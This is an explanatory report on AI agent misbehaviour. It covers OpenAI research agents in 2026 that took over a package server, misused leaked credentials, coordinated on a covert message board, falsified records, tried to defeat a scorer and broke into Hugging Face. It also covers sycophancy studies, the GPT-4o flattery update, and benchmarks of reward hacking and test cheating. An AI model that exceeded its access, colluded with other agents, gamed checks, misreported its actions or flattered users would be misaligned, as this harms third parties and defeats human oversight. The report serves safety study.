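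Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated run found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed. The agents used the credentials to create a repository on the company's site and run a small program there that relayed their web requests. This was unauthorised use of other people's accounts, though OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the later break-in.

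On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test exploited a previously unknown flaw and became administrators of the package server. Agents scanning the internal network set off an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The run continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of the server made the server unavailable. Responders then found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline, blocked the vulnerable routes and withdrew the shared login from new runs. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

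The company had treated the problem mainly as an infrastructure fault, which was natural given that a server had been compromised. But repairing the server did not change the agents' tendency to look for a way through it. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet less than 48 hours later, just after midnight on 8 July.

In addition, only some staff knew about the warnings. One team had noticed the message board in May, and responders had come across it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI monitored some agents' written reasoning, but it had concentrated on agents that staff used for coding, not those in research runs. The company estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than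 a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The failed attempt of 8 May would have been easy to dismiss by itself. By 27 June the case for stopping was much stronger, because agents had gone from asking one another for files to controlling a shared server, although they had not yet caused serious external harm.

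### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well models can attack software. Each task specifies a vulnerability in a program, which the agent must exploit to capture a flag. To measure its models' full capability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The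 transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and did not intend to release it. It is unclear from OpenAI's accounts whether this was the same model that had posted the contest results to GitHub.

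The agents were supposed to work in isolation. On 8 July, one of them found that it could create folders on the package server. Over the next seven hours, it concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the only output that the vulnerability could affect. It had noticed other agents using the same server, so it asked them for help by putting a message in a folder's name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board.

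Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. However, they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would examine the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the check.

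The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that might ruin the volunteer's own run. Some of these attempts worked. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contain a falsified record of what a command did, though all the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators examined.

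On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal data. Hundreds of agents switched to the new project. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine, and others followed.

OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

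Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarms led it to investigate on 19 July, and it connected its agents to the break-in a day later. By then, agents had also gained extensive control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

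The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

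These categories overlap, because a record of an earlier run could contain both a solution and clues about scoring. The investigators also did not check the classifications in detail. Even so, the investigators' explanation fits the circumstances better, because the agents already had a way to produce the flags and many were confident that no legitimate solution existed. It is also more worrying, since an agent that learns to defeat a scorer may be able to defeat other checks on its work.

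Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

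OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents. That combination may be rare in customer products, but agents in OpenAI's research systems had been meeting impossible tasks, persisting, and leaving messages for one another since May.

### Impossible tasks and long budgets

OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

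Impossible tasks also preceded the o1 episode and the first warning in May. The disposition is thus triggered mainly when the agent cannot complete the task in the intended way, so tests that contain only solvable tasks will rarely reveal it. Developers try to remove broken tasks, but OpenAI says it cannot guarantee a valid solution to every problem in training runs of this size.

Some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard, but ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified vulnerability. That is more than the 22% that remain unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or models have captured some flags by other routes.

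OpenAI also gave its agents different allowances of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working through a problem. Agents with larger allowances were more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the message board. This fits the retry calculation, since a longer run gives the same model more chances to find a way out.

Timing could also explain part of the increase. An agent that runs for days is more likely to be active after others have built a message board, so it has more opportunity to find the board. A fair comparison would give agents with small and large allowances access to the same board for the same length of time.

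The agents also became more capable as a group while the models stayed the same. An agent that found a credential or a working exploit could post it, and others could use it even if they lacked the skill to find it. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Testing one agent in a clean environment would not have revealed this source of capability.

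### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's review of its training runs shows that greater capability is at best half of the explanation for how models went from what o1-preview did to breaking into a real company in 2026. The disposition itself also appears to have changed.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent gained access to where OpenAI kept the copy and submitted the original code as its own work. It received a reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely.

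In another case, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser had far more power over the machine than it needed, and used this to change the time directly, which training also rewarded.

OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, though most of it was finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. In one of the runs behind the research model, agents also probed infrastructure outside their limits more often as training went on, so their disposition to do this was not constant.

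Communication between agents shows a different pattern. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply. This is the closest example in the case history to a steady tendency that becomes more harmful as models improve.

Even here, training may have changed what the agents were inclined to do. An agent gets no reward for writing a note to test a server, but an answer from another agent can help it get one. Training could therefore have favoured the serious messages without increasing the total number of messages. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began when its models generalised from an official collaboration tool they had been trained to use, and that training then reinforced the improvised version.

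The research model had also been in training while the first message board and its route to the internet existed. When its agents created a new board on 8 July, they may have been repeating something they had learned in training. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training history, so this part of the explanation depends on OpenAI's review. The company had some reason to prefer a cause it could fix, but this one also required it to admit that it had rewarded the behaviour.

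Goal persistence alone does not explain some of what happened in July, so a further disposition must have been involved. A persistent agent would protect its own chance of passing, yet many agents took risks that could only help others. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early so that the group could learn about the scorer. o1-preview could not have shown this tendency while working alone on a puzzle, because it had no other agents to help.

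### How far skill and habit can be separated

In both the o1 episode and the Hugging Face incident, a model could not complete its task as intended and responded by seeking more access. Testers in 2024 could have counted attempts that fit this description, so it is fair to say that some form of the disposition carried over, although almost everything else had changed.

| | o1-preview, 2024 | ExploitGym agents, July 2026 |
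| --- | --- | --- |
| Time allowed | At most 60 rounds of tool use per attempt | Several days for many agents |
| Other agents | None | Tens of thousands running, about 1,200 in contact |
| Hacking skill | 7.3% of professional contest puzzles, with 12 attempts each | Found unknown flaws in commercial software |
| Relevant training | Reasoning | Persistence and collaboration, with some rewards for probing outside limits |
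| What a workaround could reach | A test machine | The internet and other companies' systems |

The new skill was necessary because a model that could solve only a few professional puzzles would have been very unlikely to find the flaws that led from OpenAI's sandbox into Hugging Face's systems. The stronger habit also mattered, because skill alone does not explain why the agents kept going for days on tasks they believed were impossible.

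Expected harm depends on the product of opportunities, the attempt rate and the success probability, so there is no single answer to what share of the harm came from a change in each. If all three rose tenfold, expected harm would rise a thousandfold, and reversing any one of the changes would remove 90% of it. Each change could then appear responsible for nearly all the harm.

The rising rate of probing during training is also ambiguous, because the agents may have become more willing to probe or just better at noticing opportunities to do so. A developer needs to know which before choosing a remedy, since penalising willingness to cheat will not stop a model from noticing ways to cheat.

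OpenAI says the two models in the incident, the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, are of similar scale, but a search for agents that had used the main board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and only 122 from Sol. If OpenAI had launched equal numbers of agents on each model with equal budgets, that difference would suggest that training for persistence and collaboration mattered more than scale. But without knowing how many agents were launched on each model, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of them used the board. Models of similar scale can also differ in skill, which might explain some of the difference.

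In a test it built after the incident, OpenAI found that, without any change to the model, its production software and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold compared with the simpler instructions it uses in research. Because the setting can matter this much, the 2024 and 2026 episodes are weak evidence of how much the underlying tendency changed between them.

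A better comparison would put an older model in the conditions of July 2026, with the same impossible tasks, the same amount of time and a message board already full of other agents' discoveries. If the older model joined in as readily as the newer ones but failed at the technical steps, the main change would be skill. If it ignored the board and reported that the task was impossible, the newer models' training would be the better explanation. Outside researchers cannot run the newer models' half of this comparison because OpenAI has withdrawn and encrypted the research model.

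## Flattery

Flattery, which researchers call "sycophancy", means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Outside researchers can study it far more easily than the July 2026 break-in, because anyone can ask a chatbot for an opinion and see whether it agrees too readily. Researchers were measuring sycophancy by 2022, about three years before it alarmed the public.

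Flattery does not fit easily with the claim that rising capability makes old dispositions hazardous. Agreeing takes very little skill, so even a weak chatbot that tries to please someone often succeeds, whereas a weak agent that tries to get past a locked folder usually fails. If flattery has become more dangerous, most of the increase must come from something other than a better chance of pleasing people.

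### How training on approval rewards agreement

Many developers train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. This rewards whatever the raters liked, including responses they liked for agreeing with them.

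Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this effect in 15,000 pairs of responses that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. The model predicted about 71% of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it. All else equal, a single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

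Raters were also more likely to choose a response if it was truthful. But both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing, well-written response that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it. A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it largely by how convincing it sounds.

As Sharma and colleagues selected responses more strictly with the preference model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, some forms of flattery increased and others decreased. But the selected responses were less truthful than those they got by adding an explicit request for truthful answers to the preference model's input. The preference model could evidently select for truthfulness better than it did by default.

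### The measurements of 2022 and 2023

In the earliest tests, a user typically states a view and then asks a question related to it. Ethan Perez and colleagues used this design in 2022 in the experiments that Hadshar cites as tentative evidence that flattery increases with model size and with training on human feedback.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) also found that flattery increased with size, this time in Google's PaLM models. Across three tasks, one eight-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than the base model it came from. The models rejected plainly false sums when the user gave no opinion, so ignorance of arithmetic would not explain why they agreed with users who believed such sums. Briefly training the models further on examples where a statement's truth did not depend on the user's opinion reduced the flattery.

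Sharma and colleagues moved from stated opinions to more ordinary requests, and tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways:

- They asked for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative if the user disliked it.
- They replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
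- They suggested a wrong answer while saying they were really not sure of it. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, in Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most robust.
- They attributed 15 famous poems to the wrong poets, in 300 prompts. The assistants frequently repeated the error, even though each could name the right poet when asked.

Flattery was therefore already visible in 2023, in models that were weak by later standards. It did very little harm to the users in these tests, since a wrong answer about the largest producer of rice seldom hurts anyone.

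### One word for several habits

Newer work suggests that these tests measured more than one disposition. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved copies of models from five families, from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models, which have only learned to predict text, but appeared in every copy with further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later copies gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Reasonable doubt can't explain this, because a model that was merely unsure would give up loosely held answers more often.

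Earlier researchers had found sycophancy in base models too. Yao and colleagues identify two behaviours with different origins, which may explain the disagreement. The distinction also matters for premise 4, that a disposition survives into later models, because a developer could remove one behaviour and leave the other.

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divides flattery further into three proposed modes and studies them across 948 situations involving social pressure. A program that read only the replies identified the mode just 57.8% of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from its fourteenth layer onward. Two models with the same flattery score could therefore flatter in different modes. However, the separation may partly reflect differences between the situations, since the modes responded most strongly to different inputs.

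Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five main ways of measuring it in the literature, and no work that tested whether people perceive models' replies as sycophantic. Because the measures vary, changes in different companies' scores are hard to compare.

The largest recent count comes from Claude's developer, Anthropic, in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, and it rose from 9% to 18% when the user pushed back. People asked for guidance in about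 6% of all conversations, so roughly one conversation in 185 involved both a request for guidance and sycophancy.

Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships, using the kinds of pushback that had made Claude give in, and trained its next models on them. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it improved on other subjects too. To measure this, Anthropic had the models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic, which makes sycophancy harder to avoid. Much else changed between the models, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Another limitation is that a Claude model did the grading.

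In June 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" again in Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6, but that replies that were too discouraging or moralising had become slightly more common. A low flattery score is not enough, since a model could get one by disagreeing with everybody. Sonnet 5 also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, although Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on its behaviour.

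### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and all users had it by Friday. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that the model uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

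The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new reward resembles the raters' preferences that Sharma and colleagues studied, but it may favour flattery more strongly, because a user who clicks thumbs-up may be judging praise for their own novel, while a paid rater compares two answers to somebody else's question.

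Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

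The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured user satisfaction, which flattery produces. It counted users as satisfied even if they had just been told that a bad business plan was brilliant. This is an extreme case of people excusing an unwanted success as benign, because the person at risk is also the one who approves.

A small test would probably also have missed rare but serious consequences, just as 10,000 blocked tasks can fail to reveal a rare workaround. If the update led 1 user in 100,000 into a seriously harmful decision each week (an invented rate), a week's test on 10,000 users would probably include no such case. There would be about 5,000 cases among the 500 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The number of users would have contributed more to this harm than any plausible change in the model's skill.

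The episode is therefore weak evidence that flattery becomes hazardous as capability rises. OpenAI made a model more inclined to flatter and released it to an enormous number of people at once. This raised the attempt rate in the harm formula, when the number of opportunities was already vast. OpenAI could undo the change within days because the previous version still existed.

### What flattering advice does to people

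Nobody knows how much harm the update did. OpenAI described the model's behaviour and users described their conversations, but neither account shows what people did afterwards. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases in which others have linked sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide. Those links do not establish a cause, and a lawsuit that blames a chatbot for a death is an allegation that a court still has to test. Experiments have documented only much milder effects.

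Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time. Another set described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

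The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read either a flattering reply or one that told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was set up either to flatter them or not to. Participants who got flattering replies were more convinced that they were in the right than those who didn't, by about 2.1 and 1.6 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.3, 1.0 and 0.5 points.

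Participants nonetheless trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. A warmer style did not significantly change the effects on judgment. Neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply, so a "written by AI" label would probably not protect people from these effects.

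These effects on what people say immediately after one conversation are convincing, but they are weaker evidence of what people do later. The experiments compared flattering replies with critical ones rather than with no reply, so some of the gap may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. In the real conflicts, nobody could establish who was right, so some of the people who felt more justified may have been correct.

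### What a more capable flatterer could do

A more skilled model could make flattery harder to recognise and more harmful to believe. Suppose the sales manager with the office assistant thinks her spring campaign was a triumph, and asks the assistant to assess it. A novice assistant would reply that the campaign was fantastic, and she would enjoy the compliment and ignore it. An expert assistant would compare the campaign with an unusually bad quarter, leave out two regions for reasons that sound sensible, and produce a ten-page analysis showing a 14% gain. She could not easily check the analysis, and would use it to get money from the board for another campaign.

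In this example, the probability of success does rise if success means changing a decision rather than pleasing the user. Severity rises too, because a firm gives more important questions to an expert analyst. The example is hypothetical, and the evidence for the factors that could make a flatterer more dangerous is uneven.

The best evidence is for persuasive skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. In the first three, the targets rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings compared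 with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

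The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

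These studies measure capability but not the disposition to flatter. The researchers told the models to persuade and assigned the position to argue for, so a model could score highly without any tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The task also differs from flattery because a flatterer argues for what the user already believes. The AI models' lead over people was smaller among participants who already agreed with the proposal, perhaps because there was less room to shift their views further.

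The models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. If a flattering analyst gives the sales manager forty reasons why the campaign worked, the quantity may convince the manager.

It is less clear whether this skill has grown with recent models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, so it has grown somewhat. But when they limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and to human writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Chatbots have been able to write long answers quickly for years, and the experiments included GPT-4o. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants contacted again five to ten months later. The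 donation effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Regular use might prevent that fading, since a chatbot that someone consults every evening has many chances to renew the effect. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a conceptual analysis rather than an experiment, argues that AI systems could become stronger persuaders than people partly because they don't tire, can contact a user as often as works best, and can adjust their approach using what they learned from many other users.

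The evidence conflicts on whether an AI becomes more dangerous as it models individual users better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a larger set of experiments in which tailoring had only small effects and factual detail mattered more. OpenAI saw memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. Even if tailored arguments are no more persuasive, knowing the user helps an AI flatter them, because it has to know what they want to hear.

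Flattery becomes riskier when people use an AI as an adviser, even if the AI is no more capable. In Anthropic's sample, people asked about medication doses, infant care, immigration and debt, and some said they used AI because they could not afford or reach a professional. Only 22% mentioned having sought help elsewhere. A second opinion can help people notice when the AI's advice was too flattering.

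### Finding the habit and judging its severity

OpenAI describes the April 2025 failure mostly as one of detection. Its evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch flattery, and its A/B tests lacked the right signals. But Sharma and colleagues had released a set of tests for flattery 18 months earlier, after trying them on two of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged flattery, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

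An earlier judgment that flattery was not serious better explains the missing test. At that time, the safety tests that could stop a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of the release process. A company that regards a behaviour as a question of tone has little reason to build a test that can block a launch, or to delay the launch when testers report that something feels wrong.

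In fairness to OpenAI, severity was hard to judge from the evidence available in 2023. Tests about rice and misattributed poems did not show what would happen when people asked the same kind of model whether to leave their husbands. OpenAI says it saw less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year before the update. If so, the low rating may have been reasonable at first and then become outdated as people changed how they used the product, even with no change in the models' tendency to flatter. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

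Developers need to follow up with users to learn how serious the remaining flattery is, because even better tests of replies rely on transcripts, which end before the user acts on the advice. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance. Hackenburg and colleagues got 2,782 participants to rate their opinions again months later, so long follow-ups are practical. A developer could ask the same number of users whether they ever made an apology or quit a job they had discussed with the model.

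## Whether dispositions stay the same as models grow more capable

Premise 4 requires only that a disposition persist in later models. To forecast harm from the attempts they count in a weak model, testers also need to know whether later models will make such attempts more or less often.

A disposition may stay roughly constant if it comes from something every generation of models shares, such as human writing in the training data. It may strengthen if developers use more reinforcement learning, or if more capable models find more shortcuts. It may weaken if models get better at inferring what users want, for example that someone who asks for a working program does not want the failing test deleted.

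A skilled model also needs shortcuts less often. Suppose the office assistant gets stuck on one task in ten and tries a forbidden workaround on a fifth of those, or 2% of all tasks. Its successor gets stuck on one task in fifty and also tries a workaround on a fifth of those, or 0.4% of all tasks. The rate per task has fallen fivefold, but the rate per blocked task hasn't changed. Some studies measure the first rate and others the second, which explains part of their disagreement.

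### The car that never merged

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on this question, with agents much simpler than today's language models. In four simulations, the agents controlled cars in traffic, set social distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or played the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, the researchers defined a *true reward*, which expressed what the designers wanted. They then trained agents on nine *proxy rewards*, each of which resembled one of the true rewards but left something out or gave it the wrong weight.

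The experiments varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of their neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. As a check, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

In one traffic simulation, cars from a ramp had to merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed as a proxy. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp and left them there.

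A hypothetical example shows why this raised the proxy score, average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on a three-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, the 20 cars travel at 24 metres per second and the merging car averages 20, so the average speed is 23.8 and the average trip takes 126 seconds. If it waits, the others can travel at 30 metres per second, which raises the average speed to 28.6 even though one car is standing still. If that car waits an hour before driving on, the average trip takes 271 seconds. Waiting therefore raises the proxy score by 20% but more than doubles the average commute.

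In experiments by Pan and colleagues, larger networks earned less true reward under five of the nine proxy rewards. Under four of those five, the true reward fell sharply at a certain network size, where the agents switched to a different strategy, a change the researchers call a *phase transition*. They also tried to detect the bad strategies automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted network that had only four hidden units. For the merging task, they had 23 clearly labelled agents, 7 of them problematic. Two of their three detectors did little better than chance.

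A tester who had watched only the small agents would have seen none of them block a merge, so these results show the limits of counting attempts. They don't show that a disposition carried over from a weak model to a strong one, because Pan and colleagues trained the agents separately. The incentive stayed the same, and the larger networks found a new way to respond to it.

The harm in some of the other cases is also debatable. Larger insulin agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as low cost, pricing an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32. At those prices, preventing one visit offsets the cost of about 4,200 extra units, and the larger agents' treatment was more expensive overall. A patient who cared more about safety than money would have preferred the larger agents.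 In Riverraid, where one proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger agents flew better and the true score rose too.

### Cheating on coding tests

Most of the evidence about current language models comes from programming, where a computer can check whether code passes a test. Researchers set up tasks in which a model can pass the test without doing what the user asked.

In some studies the model can't pass the tests honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification, so any pass had to be a cheat. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, applied the same idea to 20 small tasks and much newer models.

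Other researchers used tasks that had legitimate solutions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files they could read and edit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs, and included shortcuts such as a file that contained the answers. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 whole systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel, and measured the gap between an agent's score on tests it could see and its score on hidden tests that combined the same features.

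| Study | Honest pass possible? | Models | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | No | 8, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of repairs to real software, but on 2.9% of a set of short problems |
| Gabor and colleagues | Yes, on most problems | 10 on the same scaffold, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | No significant overall trend over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models |
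| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and several other models | Smaller gaps for stronger models, but none at zero |
| Thaman | Yes | 13, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 | From 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
| Ozer and Nti | No | 7, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% for two Claude models, 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 100% for Gemini 3.6 Flash |

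SpecBench provides the clearest evidence that behaviour improves with capability, but only weak evidence about disposition. One agent plainly cheated when asked to write a compiler, producing a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an honest beginner could also produce a gap by writing a database whose commands work separately and fail in combination. Stronger models build better software, so their gaps would shrink even if their inclination to cheat stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues also measured general capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which is a rough guide to skill at building an operating system.

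EvilGenie has a similar problem. Its tasks are fixed, so a better model solves more of them and has less reason to cheat. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that cheating may simply move to harder tasks as models improve. Thaman tested a similar idea by making the honest work harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models cheated more, with the rate rising from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be chance.

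Impossible tasks remove this difficulty, because no amount of honest skill helps. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on these tasks, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. But their measure counts only cheats that work, so a weak model that tries to rig a test and fails gets the same score as an honest one. Editing a test file takes little skill, but some of the other tricks take a lot, so part of the rise could come from models cheating more skillfully rather than trying to cheat more often.

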